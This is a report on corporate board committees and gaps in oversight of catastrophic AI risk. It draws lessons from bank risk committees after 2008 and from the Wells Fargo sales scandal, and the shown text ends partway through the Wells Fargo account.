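# How dividing AI oversight among board committees can leave catastrophic risks without an owner

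## How boards divide oversight and how a risk can lose its owner

A board of directors supervises a company's executives on behalf of its shareholders. At a listed company most directors are part-timers from outside, so they do much of their work in committees of a few directors each. Over the past few years boards have added artificial intelligence to the work of these committees. One committee may hear about technology and security, another about ethics, and another about legal compliance. Some of these companies build AI systems whose failure or misuse could kill many people or do far more damage than the company could ever pay for. A risk of this kind that falls between the committees, or outside all of them, is unowned, meaning that no identifiable body has to receive reports about it, judge how serious it is and see that somebody acts. The history of banks, Boeing and the AI developers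 themselves offers some evidence on how often this happens and whether the division of labour is to blame.

### What a board hands over and what it keeps

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where subsection (a) of *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a company's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board. Directors rarely manage the business themselves. They hire and replace the chief executive, approve strategy and large purchases, and review how executives handle risk. The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, list all of these among the board's key functions.

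Section 141(c) allows the board to delegate parts of this work to committees of one or more directors. A committee can use any power the board gives it, except that it cannot approve measures the statute reserves for a shareholder vote or change the bylaws. These exceptions matter little for AI. A board may let a three-person committee halt a product launch, or only let it discuss the launch with management. Most boards record this choice in a charter, which sets out what the committee must oversee and what it may decide.

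Lawyers advise boards to keep charters short. Lipton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Committee Guide*, recommend limiting charters to what is necessary and feasible, because a committee's failure to carry out a review that its charter calls for may count as evidence of a lack of due care. This is sound advice for any single committee, but it also gives boards a reason to leave out dangers that nobody yet knows how to assess, including many of the dangers of advanced AI.

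All directors remain responsible for work the board delegates to a committee. Delaware courts place "ultimate responsibility" for managing the company on the board, and the OECD likewise treats committees in general as monitors and advisers, with the whole board answerable for decisions. Formally, then, any risk that no committee covers belongs to the full board, but that responsibility does not by itself cause anyone to report the risk to the board. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from committees and officers, and a large company could hardly function otherwise, because no director can recheck everything. A committee's report can be accurate about every item in its charter and omit a danger outside it, and directors who read it have no particular reason to ask for more. Shareholders can sue directors who fail in bad faith to monitor the company, as Boeing's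 shareholders did, but a lawsuit comes after the event.

### The usual committees and the chief risk officer

Almost all large company boards have the same three committees. Tonello, in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, found that in 2025 every company in those two share indexes had an audit committee, which oversees the accounts, the financial controls and the auditors. Almost all had a compensation committee, which oversees executives' pay, and a nominating and governance committee, which looks for new directors and oversees the board's own rules. Nearly half of the Russell 3000 had three committees or fewer. Bigger companies had more, and 38% of the S&P 500 had at least five. Information technology and communications companies were among those with the fewest, with roughly 60% having three or fewer.

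Nearly half of financial firms have a risk committee, whose main task is to oversee risk across the whole company. These committees are much less common elsewhere, and where there is none, the audit committee usually oversees that risk. Lipton and colleagues cite a February 2025 survey of audit committee members in which 52% said their own committee oversaw risk across the enterprise, 28% said the full board did, and 19% said a separate risk committee did. Some boards also have a technology committee. *7 questions boards should ask about 2026 proxy season*, by the accountancy firm EY, reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 10% in 2018.

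All of these committees depend on someone inside the company to tell them what is going on. For risk, the obvious person is a chief risk officer, an executive who measures and reports risk across the company without running any of the businesses that create it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts the practice of older industries to AI developers, separates this officer from the "risk owners", the senior managers who each answer for a particular risk and make the decisions about it. The reasoning is that an executive with a deadline is badly placed to judge whether meeting it is safe. A risk can have a manager as its owner and still have no owner on the board. BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) summarises international standards for banks, which call for a chief risk officer with access to the board and for reports on individual, aggregate and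 emerging risks. A committee that oversees only one part of a risk cannot work out the aggregate figure for itself.

### Where AI goes

AI fits none of these committees especially well, and companies have mostly assigned it to existing ones. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that about 40% of the Fortune 100 companies EY reviewed in 2025 had told investors that at least one committee oversaw AI, up from 11% a year earlier. Companies usually chose the audit committee. Those that chose a technology or governance committee tended to describe its work more fully, using terms such as responsible development and ethical application, and were more likely to write AI into the committee's charter than those that chose the audit committee.

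PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) gives an example of how a board can divide AI oversight among its committees. The audit committee oversees AI risks, model governance and AI in financial reporting; the compensation committee oversees the effects on workforce, pay and culture; and the nominating and governance committee oversees what the company tells investors about AI and the board's own education. In *How Boards Can Enhance Technology Oversight to Unlock Potential* (2025), also on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a director of an insurance company described a different division. The audit and risk committee oversaw technology risk, the finance and investment committee oversaw spending on digital projects, and the corporate development committee oversaw technology mergers. That board discussed a technology committee and decided it did not need one,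 which may well have been right for an insurer.

For a company that builds powerful models, the split is more awkward because the board receives information in separate streams. Engineers and security staff report test results and intrusions, ethics and policy staff report on fairness and acceptable use, and lawyers report on what regulators require. Schuett (2022) observed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely thought of themselves as responsible for managing risk, while the risk teams at big technology companies dealt mostly with business risks such as litigation and reputation. Suppose testers find that a model gives useful help with a weapon. The technical team may treat this as a test score, the ethics team as a question about the usage policy, and the compliance team as a question about whether a statute requires a filing.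 All three teams can do their work well without anyone deciding whether the company should go ahead with the model.

### The case for dividing the work anyway

Boards have good reasons to divide oversight among committees. A director who can scrutinise an auditor's report may not be able to assess an evaluation of a model's hacking skills. Lipton and colleagues argue that matching risks to the expertise of different committees may be worth more than having a single committee specialise in risk. Time is as scarce as expertise. The OECD suggests separating audit from risk partly to avoid overloading the audit committee, and a committee responsible for the accounts, cybersecurity, AI and everything else would have only minutes at each meeting for most of them.

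Overlap also catches mistakes. Two committees looking at the same danger from different angles will waste some effort, but Schuett argues that with catastrophic risks a company should err towards too much coverage. He also quotes the standard complaint about layered risk management, that when several people are in charge, nobody really is. Both points seem right. Which matters more in a given company probably depends on whether both committees examine the whole risk or each examines only its own half.

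There is some evidence that committees leave a board less informed. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021), in *Death by committee?*, studied American boards over a period when committees made up wholly of outside directors grew from 25% of all director meetings in 1996 to 45% by 2010. They theorize that executives who belong to a committee share what they know, while executives who attend only by invitation have a motive to withhold some of it, because information is their remaining source of influence. Consistent with this theory, outside directors' own purchases of company shares performed worse as outsider-only committees held more of the meetings, as though those directors knew less. A one-standard-deviation rise in these committees' share of meetings was also associated with a 0.72% weaker market reaction when the company announced an acquisition.

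These are correlations, and they concern takeovers and share prices rather than accidents. Adams and colleagues are wary of basing policy on them. Boards also put outsiders in charge to stop executives from judging their own work. Still, the distance from management that makes an outside safety committee's judgment worth having also makes it easier for management to withhold information from the committee.

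### Harm that falls outside the company

Catastrophic risk here means the possibility of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control, with most of the harm falling on people outside the company. Some statutes define the term with numerical thresholds. The risk is hard for a board to see because outsiders would bear most of the harm.

Directors of a Delaware company owe their duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. The OECD also expects boards to deal fairly with affected communities, but its principles still call for directors to act in the best interest of the company and its shareholders. A committee that reviews "risk" will therefore tend to take that to mean risk to the company, such as fines, lost customers, repair bills and lawsuits, and to count harm to outsiders only to the extent that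 it costs the company money.

Companies do bear some of the cost of the harm they cause. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, about AI in general, that they have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) had already applied similar reasoning to disasters, whose victims may be neither the company nor its customers. A company also can't lose more than it has. Legal scholars call an injurer "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the term to AI developers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes that solvency typically limits liability in practice, whatever the law allows. A company with $10 billion in assets would therefore lose the same amount in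 an accident that did $100 billion of harm as in one that did $10 billion.

A board does not have to measure this way. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* describes a fictional rule that requires a developer to reach a certain level of security if its model gets a certain score on a test of hacking ability. The rule is meant to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. It counts damage the model causes, no matter who pays for it.

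### Four ways to lose track of a risk

A risk can go unattended for different reasons, which call for different fixes. This report distinguishes four gaps in oversight to compare the banks, Boeing and the AI companies. Its labels for them are not standard terms in law or corporate governance.

- Coverage gap: no committee's charter includes the risk.
- Boundary gap: several committees each see part of the risk and none judges the whole.
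- Information gap: a committee is responsible, but the relevant facts do not reach it.
- Authority gap: a committee has the facts but cannot require a delay, a safeguard or a stop.

The closest earlier work is Schuett's account of "gaps in risk coverage", which mainly concerns teams of staff below the board. The causes he lists include a risk for which nobody is responsible, two teams that each assume the other is covering it, and a responsible person who lacks the expertise, information or time. He does not list a lack of authority as a cause. He answers the objection that such gaps are rare and minor by pointing to the moderate and severe cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of things that have gone wrong with AI, but concedes that no public data shows how many of them came from a gap in coverage.

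Coverage and boundary gaps leave a risk without an owner. With an information or authority gap, a committee owns the risk, at least in name, and its charter may be excellent. Outsiders can easily confuse the two kinds of failure because charters are often all they can see, and the confusion leads to the wrong remedy. After a disaster, somebody usually proposes a new committee, but that doesn't help when information never gets within two levels of the boardroom. This can happen even if nobody lies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* describes how people at each level of management have an incentive to pass on good news, so those at the top may receive a small fraction of the information they need. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends a team of auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Such a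 team can supply missing information, but it won't help a committee that already knows enough and can only make recommendations. In that case, the board has to rewrite the committee's charter to give it more authority.

### An invented accident

A hypothetical company runs an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious accident. The accident would bring $200 million in penalties, which the compliance committee oversees, and $300 million in recovery costs, which the technology committee oversees. An ethics committee reviews only whether products treat people fairly. Under board rules, any matter with an expected yearly loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its yearly probability) of $4 million or more goes to the full board.

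| Loss | Who sees it | Cost if the accident happens | Expected yearly loss | Reaches the full board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Compliance committee | $200 million | $2 million | No |
| Recovery | Technology committee | $300 million | $3 million | No |
| Penalties and recovery together | Nobody | $500 million | $5 million | It would |
| Harm to outsiders | Nobody | $50 billion | $500 million | No |

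Each committee applied the rule correctly to its own share of the loss, yet the full board isn't told about a risk that exceeds the board's limit. Splitting the loss between two committees shrinks the figure each one works with but doesn't change how likely the accident is. With enough committees, a board could keep almost any risk under almost any threshold. Real boards seldom have a probability as precise as 1%, but vaguer estimates would hardly make the two shares easier to combine.

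This is a boundary gap, and coordination closes it. The two chairs could share what they know, or a chief risk officer could add up the figures. Lipton and colleagues recommend that the audit committee discuss with the other committees who is responsible for which risk, and that discussion might be enough.

Pooling the two committees' figures would not reveal the $50 billion in harm to outsiders, because neither committee counted it. The total would be only $5 million a year, the company's own expected losses. On that basis, the full board would refuse to spend more than $5 million a year to eliminate the risk. It would consider a safeguard that cost $20 million a year and prevented the accident entirely a waste of money, although the safeguard would remove $505 million a year in expected harm.

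The threat of lawsuits might lead the company to count some of the harm to outsiders. If it had $10 billion in assets and expected its victims to win all of it, its expected liability would be about $100 million a year, which is far more than the board's limit but only a fifth of the harm to outsiders. This figure also assumes that victims could trace the damage to the company and that someone inside was responsible for estimating such claims in advance, which nobody in the example is. The harm to outsiders is a coverage gap that the company can close only by widening some committee's remit to include that harm, whether or not the company would ever have to pay for it.

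## Bank risk committees before and after the 2008 crisis

At large banks before 2008, as at the invented company, different people measured different parts of the same danger. In 2007 several banks discovered that the total was far larger than they had thought. American regulators responded by requiring a board committee that oversees only risk, so banking is a good place to check whether a dedicated committee helps.

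### Who watched risk before the crisis

A bank can lose money because borrowers don't repay (credit risk), because the things it owns fall in price (market risk), or because it runs short of cash when lenders and depositors pull out (liquidity risk). Before the crisis, many banks had separate staff reporting on each of these, and one board committee often received whatever reached the board. *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (2009), which David Walker wrote at the British prime minister's request, found that many UK banks had left risk to the audit committee.

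Walker thought audit committees were poorly suited to overseeing risk. They mostly look backward, checking whether the accounts are right and whether executives followed the board's policies. Deciding how much risk to take next year is a different job, and new accounting and reporting rules had already given audit committees more than enough to do.

Walker's review cites figures from the accountancy firm Deloitte showing that half of the banks in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British listed companies, had a separate risk committee, compared with 19% of all companies in the index. The review also lists the board committees of nine banks, which can be compared with how those banks fared.

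| Bank | Board committee for risk | Position by the end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Risk committee | Took no British government capital |
| HSBC | None separate from audit | Took no British government capital |
| Standard Chartered | Combined audit and risk committee | Took no British government capital |
| Lloyds | Risk oversight committee | Partly state-owned |
| Royal Bank of Scotland | None separate from audit | Mostly state-owned |
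| HBOS | None separate from audit | Bought by Lloyds |
| Alliance & Leicester | Risk committee | Bought by Santander |
| Bradford & Bingley | Balance sheet management committee | Nationalised |
| Northern Rock | Risk committee | Nationalised |

Nine banks are too few to prove much, and since the list comes from 2008 annual reports, some of the committees may have been new. Still, Northern Rock failed despite having a risk committee and HSBC survived without one, so the lack of a committee doesn't readily explain which banks failed.

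### Citigroup's $55 billion

At Citigroup, the American bank, a single danger fell under three headings. Its investment bank packaged bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) into securities called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, and sold them in slices. Holders of the top slice, known as super-senior, were paid first, so losses would reach that slice only after wiping out the ones below it. Citigroup kept a lot of super-senior slices. It had also sold some CDO securities with a "liquidity put", a promise to buy them back if the holders could no longer finance them.

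On October 15, 2007, Citigroup told the public that it had $13 billion of subprime exposure. The figure it presented to its board and its Corporate Audit and Risk Committee was $55 billion, which included the original $13 billion, $16 billion of super-senior slices and $27 billion of puts (the amounts are rounded). All three would lose money if enough American homeowners stopped paying their mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, later asked Robert Rubin, a former chairman of the bank, to explain the discrepancy and the delay.

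The committee had risk in its name, so this was not a coverage gap. Some people at Citigroup had also noticed the two larger items. Barnes (2010), who had worked in the bank's risk department, testified that the market risk unit set a single limit covering the super-senior slices, including those behind the puts. That limit already covered $43 billion of the $55 billion. The unit also produced daily risk reports and sent weekly commentary to senior managers. But limiting a position's size does little good if everyone believes the position can hardly lose money.

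The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, was more critical. Its *Supervisory Letter to Citigroup* (2008) followed two examinations, one of the risk information the board received and the other of how the bank valued and managed these positions. Columbia Journalism Review's *Bloomberg Reveals Citi's Deceptive Reporting* (2011) quotes the letter's findings that risk management had "insufficient authority" and that the board "had no effective oversight role". In this report's terms, these findings describe an authority gap among the risk staff and probably an information gap above them.

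Thomas Maheras, former co-head of the investment bank, disagreed. He told the Commission that experienced managers and an independent risk group had supervised the CDO business properly and that the board had received appropriate information (Maheras, 2010). He had an obvious interest in saying so. The OCC wasn't neutral either, because it had been supervising Citigroup, and its letter reviewed the bank's response to three years of the OCC's own demands. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because a board can receive every report it is supposed to get and still not understand that subprime mortgages back its "super-senior" securities.

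### What the supervisors found

Other firms had problems similar to Citigroup's. The Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of financial regulators from several countries, sent a questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms and interviewed their executives in November 2007. Its *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) reports that several firms had more total exposure to subprime mortgages than they had first recognised. Some had assumed that super-senior slices, which had almost no price history, would behave like top-rated company bonds, which have a long and stable one.

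Much of the difference in firms' losses came from how well they shared information internally. A bank's consumer lending staff could see borrowers falling behind on their payments. At some of the firms that avoided large losses, that news reached the people accumulating mortgage securities for new CDOs, who cut back, while at others it stayed within the lending business and managers elsewhere kept buying. Layers of management also filtered the information that reached the top. At some firms, managers raised their concerns with the most senior executives as early as the summer of 2006, when selling or insuring the positions was still cheap. Other firms didn't begin those discussions until 2007, when it was becoming too late.

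None of the firms cited a lack of independence among risk staff as a problem, but at the firms that did badly, risk staff dealt less with the people running the businesses. This complicates the usual advice about independence and is consistent with the finding by Adams and colleagues that committees of outsiders may learn less.

The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged the firms' habits, and it's easy to find poor communication at a firm that has just lost billions. They also wrote mostly about executives and little about board committees.

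For the Senior Supervisors Group's second report, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), twenty large firms graded themselves in early 2009 against recommendations from regulators and the industry. All twenty gave themselves full marks for roles and responsibilities, and nineteen did so for their risk committee, though the published grades don't separate committees of directors from committees of executives. Only seven gave themselves full marks for identifying concentrations of risk (too much exposure to one borrower, market or product), and only six for monitoring.

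Firms had set up formal structures for overseeing risk but often couldn't produce the figures those structures needed. One firm could calculate within a day what a single large trading partner owed it, but in the autumn of 2008 it needed that figure for a dozen or more partners at once. The supervisors thought even these grades were too generous. They called the changes to reporting lines "low-hanging fruit" and blamed much of the remaining trouble on old computer systems, many left over from mergers, and on the low standing of risk staff compared with staff who brought in revenue. Several senior managers admitted that their firms had taken different risks from the ones their boards believed they were taking.

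### Walker's separate committee

Walker's diagnosis was much the same. He blamed defective information and analytical tools, and poor judgment about what the information meant, and wrote that the main deficiencies of bank boards had "related much more to patterns of behaviour than to organisation". He nevertheless recommended that every bank or life insurer in the FTSE 100 have a board risk committee separate from the audit committee, with a majority of outside directors and an outside director as chair. He said the two committees should share at least one member, the chair of the audit committee, and should "err on the side of overlap rather than underlap" where their duties met.

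He paid as much attention to the chief risk officer, who was to have direct access to the committee's chair. The chief executive could not remove the officer without the board's agreement, and the officer should be able to veto a product launch or transaction where necessary. Another of his proposals bears directly on the authority gap. The bank should delay or drop any new product that left the risk committee or the board "uncomprehending or undecided". Under that rule, failing to understand super-senior CDOs would have been reason enough to stop buying them.

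Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at HBOS, and the barrister Peter Hamilton wanted Walker to go further. They proposed that risk, compliance and internal audit staff report to a dedicated outside director instead of to executives, because of the personal danger of "speaking truth to power". Walker thought the proposal drew on very specific circumstances, and he kept the chief risk officer's reporting line to the executives.

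The law firm Mayer Brown noted the opposite concern, that with a risk committee in place, the other directors would come to see risk as a matter for specialists. Any committee can have this effect, but it is worse with risk, because risk affects nearly everything a bank's board decides. The Institute of Directors' *The Walker Review of corporate governance* (2022), which assesses Walker's draft of July 2009, warns that several of the proposals on risk and pay would be irrelevant or undesirable outside finance. Walker himself based the recommendation for a risk committee on the particular features of banks and life insurers, including the costs their failure imposes on others, and did not claim that other industries needed one.

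### The American rule

In the United States the committee became a legal requirement, in four steps.

In section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress directed the Federal Reserve to require risk committees at publicly traded bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $10 billion in assets. Each committee had to oversee risk across the whole company and include at least one risk management expert. The Federal Reserve implemented this in 2014 through Regulation YY, which set fuller requirements for companies with at least $50 billion. In 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the $10 billion threshold to $50 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) then revised Regulation YY to match and sorted banks with $100 billion or more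 into four categories of strictness.

| Assets of the holding company | Under the 2014 rule | Since the 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $50 billion | Risk committee, if publicly traded | No requirement |
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Risk committee with fuller duties, including liquidity risk | Risk committee and chief risk officer |
| $100 billion or more | Risk committee with fuller duties, including liquidity risk | Risk committee and chief risk officer, with liquidity risk among the committee's duties |

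These thresholds were still in force in the summer of 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* had a separate part for companies between $50 billion and $100 billion, and the Code's *Risk Committee Requirement for Foreign Banking Organizations* used the same range for foreign banks. A company that grows past $50 billion has about two years to comply.

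The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) requires the risk committee to have a written charter approved by the board, report directly to the board, meet at least once a quarter and keep full records, including of its decisions on risk. Overseeing risk management must be the committee's "sole and exclusive function", so an audit committee can't double as the risk committee at any company the rule covers. The committee approves and periodically reviews the company's risk policies, and oversees the systems for carrying them out worldwide. Those systems must be able to identify emerging risks as well as familiar ones.

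The rule's standards for members are loose. The chair must be an outsider who has not worked for the company in the previous three years and has no close relative who was recently one of its executives. At least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The rule sets no such tests for the other members, so a committee of five could comply even if the chair were the only independent director and the only risk expert.

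The chief risk officer oversees the setting of risk limits for the whole company, checks that the businesses keep to them, and must tell the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management. The officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive. Reporting to the committee lets the officer bring directors bad news without the chief executive's approval, while reporting to the chief executive helps the officer stay in touch with the business between the committee's four meetings a year. The company must also pay the officer in a way that doesn't reward optimism about risk.

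Compared with Walker's proposals, the American committee rule is stronger on information than on authority. It requires the committee to receive and review reports, but it doesn't require a veto for the chief risk officer or a delay when directors don't understand a product, and it leaves the officer's dismissal to the company. A board can still grant all these powers itself.

### Do the committees reduce risk?

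The most encouraging study is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* by Ellul and Yerramilli (2013). They scored just over 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. A company scored well if it had a chief risk officer who was senior and well paid relative to the chief executive, and if its risk committee was experienced and met often. They compared these scores with tail risk, measured as the average return on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

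Reporting lines also seem to matter. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that in 2007 and 2008, American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive had smaller share price losses, and their return on equity held up better. The usual marks of good governance, such as a high share of independent directors, made no difference or were associated with worse results.

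Neither study isolates the committee's effect. Ellul and Yerramilli's score combines it with the rank and pay of an executive, and Aebi and colleagues' main result is about that executive alone. Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and Ye studied the committee itself in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021) and found that setting one up did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that this should be expected, because a good risk committee helps a bank take the right amount of risk for its shareholders, and for some banks that means more risk. Many large, complex banks had created one before the law required it, which fits their theory.

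All of these comparisons face a selection problem, because banks that choose to have a strong committee differ from banks that don't. Suppose that trading banks have a risk score of 10 and simple lenders a score of 4, and that a committee always lowers the score by 2. If only the trading banks set up committees, a researcher will find an average of 8 at banks with a committee and 4 at banks without one, and may conclude that committees are dangerous. Selection can also make a risk officer look more effective than he or she is, because cautious directors may both hire a powerful risk officer and turn down risky business. Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by following the same banks over time, which removes the effect of any difference between banks that stays constant. This method can't remove the effect of directors becoming more cautious and, in the same few years, both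 strengthening the risk function and cutting risky business.

A legal mandate avoids some of the difficulty because it forces committees on boards that had not chosen them. In *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen studied the Dodd-Frank mandate and found no good evidence that requiring a risk committee or a chief risk officer made banks safer. Their test was limited because the law affected a modest number of banks, every large bank was adjusting to other new rules at the same time, and the years that followed were too calm to show well whether the requirements protect banks in a crisis.

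The results are compatible if banks are protected by having boards that want to hear bad news. Such a board will probably build a strong risk function, while a law can make a reluctant board build something that looks the same from outside. This explanation is a guess, but it agrees with what Walker and the supervisors wrote about behaviour, and later failures at banks with fully compliant committees also support it.

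These studies also mainly measure how the bank fares, using its share price, profits or bad loans. Like the committees at the invented company, they leave out most of the harm to outsiders, including taxpayers, whose liability in the crisis Walker described as effectively unlimited.

### What an AI developer could borrow

Walker singled out banks because their failure harms people who had no say in it. That reason applies at least as well to a company whose models could help someone build a weapon. An AI developer could adopt several parts of the bank model fairly easily, including one committee whose charter covers the whole risk and a risk officer whom the chief executive can't quietly dismiss. The rule about delaying a product that the directors don't understand might be even more useful at an AI company than at a bank.

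An AI developer adopting the bank model would have to change what the risk committee covers. Walker wanted bank risk committees to concentrate on borrowing, liquidity and other financial risks, and he warned that information technology and operational risks might compete for their attention. That was reasonable for a bank in 2009, but an AI developer that copied the charter word for word would have a committee that focused on its finances and treated the risks from its most dangerous product as a distraction.

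Banks also have three supports that AI developers mostly lack. The first is a common unit, money, in which a bank can state and combine most of its risks. Banks often do this through value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare bad days. But some of the firms in the Senior Supervisors Group's first survey stressed that a measure built on past prices was unlikely to capture a shock worse than any in the record. The measure failed on super-senior CDOs, which were new. The gravest AI risks have no loss record, so they resemble those CDOs much more than ordinary lending, and a committee that waits for a reliable number before acting on them could wait a very long time.

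Capital rules are the second support. Regulators make banks fund part of their business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when the risk committee is wrong. AI developers face no general equivalent, and such capital would do little for people killed in an accident.

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, 2017) describes how government supervisors monitor large banks for unsafe practices as well as breaches of the law, and see that the banks correct them. At the biggest banks, teams of examiners work on the company all year round and can call on specialists. The OCC (2010) told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it had 40 economists and mathematicians with doctorates who helped to test banks' risk models. Citigroup got into serious trouble despite this kind of supervision, but its examiners could demand to see what the board had been told, and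 they did. Examiners may also read the records that Regulation YY requires a risk committee to keep of its decisions. Some AI laws now require developers to report to the authorities, but an AI company's risk committee will seldom have a government expert on site who asks to see its minutes.

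## Failures at two banks that had risk committees

Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank both had a board risk committee when they got into trouble, each made up largely of the chairs of the board's other committees. This is a sensible way to keep risks from falling between committees, since what the audit or finance committee knew could easily reach the people responsible for risk across the whole bank, but it did not prevent the trouble at either bank. In 2015 Wells Fargo's risk committee asked how many employees the bank had dismissed for sales misconduct and received a figure about a tenth of the true number. Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017, and that risk helped cause its collapse in 2023.

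### Unwanted accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division that ran its branches, gave employees targets for how many accounts, cards and other products to sell. People there called many of the sales plans "50/50" because only half the regions could expect to meet them. Many employees believed that missing a target could cost them their jobs, and some opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In *Performance of the Wells Fargo & Company Directors*, a letter to the bank's board, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision put the number of potentially unauthorised accounts at several million (Gibson, 2018).

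The most detailed account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's independent directors produced with a law firm after 100 interviews. The California State Assembly noted that one of the four was Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the risk committee. In *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, Bloxham (2017) complained that the directors mostly ignored the board's own central role. The complaint seems fair, because the directors covered the board's mistakes in about one of the report's 110 pages. The report's dates and figures, many of which reflect badly on the bank, are more useful than its verdicts.

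### What each committee heard

The audit and examination committee was the first to hear about sales misconduct and did the least with the information. From at least 2002, its papers mentioned "gaming" or sales misconduct, often in a quarterly report of 50 to 150 pages that also covered embezzlement, expense fraud and tellers who forced their cash drawers to balance. From 2005 on, the executive overview mentioned the subject only twice. The committee's main job was overseeing the bank's financial statements, and unused customer accounts had almost no effect on those.

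The human resources committee oversaw the risks of incentive pay, so it was the natural place to ask whether sales targets were causing the cheating. Nobody raised the subject with the committee until February 2014, when the chief risk officer and the head of human resources recommended monitoring the issue. A year later they told the committee that the Community Bank had taken appropriate action and that nobody's pay needed adjusting.

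The corporate responsibility committee apparently heard nothing about the sales misconduct. Patricia Callahan, a senior executive who was at times the committee's main contact in management, knew that the bank dismissed about 1,000 people a year for it but didn't bring this up. The board didn't change the committee's charter to require fuller reports on customers' complaints until after the scandal.

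The board created the risk committee in 2011. In February 2014, two months after the *Los Angeles Times* wrote about misconduct in local branches, managers first listed sales practices as one of the committee's 19 noteworthy risks. The committee wanted Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, to address in April whether the pressure of sales goals caused bad behaviour. She couldn't attend because of jury duty and didn't present for another year.

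In December 2014 the chief risk officer emailed Hernandez that there was a "good story" on sales practices, but that he didn't think the committee wanted to hear good stories. Hernandez replied that it still wanted to hear this one. Two months later management lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium. When Tolstedt finally appeared before the committee in April 2015, members found her superficial and too optimistic. Within a week the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank.

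### The 230 dismissals

Hernandez asked for a fuller presentation on May 19, 2015. John Stumpf, the chief executive, told the staff preparing it that the committee would probably want to know how many employees the bank had dismissed. A revised draft put the figure at about 1% of the regional bank's employees for 2013 and 2014, but somebody deleted it during a conference call. None of the participants the investigators interviewed could remember why. The emails suggest that the Community Bank's risk officer, backed by Tolstedt, had called the figure unreliable, although the head of internal investigations defended it.

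The committee instead heard that one investigation, which had begun in Southern California, had led to 230 dismissals, although the bank's records contained much larger numbers. Even the lower number shocked the directors, and several left the meeting believing that the problem was largely local.

| Year | Dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct | When directors received the figure |
|---|---|---|
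| 2011 | 935 | September 2016, as part of a total |
| 2012 | 1,142 | September 2016, as part of a total |
| 2013 | 1,229 | September 2016, as part of a total |
| 2014 | 1,293 (1,327 in a later count) | May 2016 |
| 2015 | 960 | May 2016 |

The 230 dismissals were about 9% of the 2,522 departures in 2013 and 2014. In September 2016, directors learned from the bank's settlements with the authorities that dismissals between January 2011 and March 2016 totaled about 5,300. The yearly figures add up to slightly more, probably because they include resignations. The audit and examination committee had received the first accurate yearly numbers in May 2016, a year after the risk committee asked for them.

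Other executives besides Tolstedt knew about the dismissals. In April 2014 the chief risk officer, whose job was to report to the risk committee, asked at a meeting of senior managers how many people the Community Bank had dismissed the year before. He was told about 1,000, which surprised and worried him. The head of human resources, who was also there, objected strongly. Yet by Wells Fargo's own account, the directors heard nothing about large-scale dismissals until they were told of the 230, thirteen months later.

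### Why nobody added up the cases

Wells Fargo's managers often told each division to "run it like you own it". Each division's risk staff answered to the head of that division. The chief risk officer could warn and persuade but couldn't order the Community Bank to change anything, and he relied for information on a risk officer who worked for Carrie Tolstedt, the Community Bank's head. When a regional leader spoke to the chief risk officer about unrealistic sales goals in 2012, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him and "toe the line".

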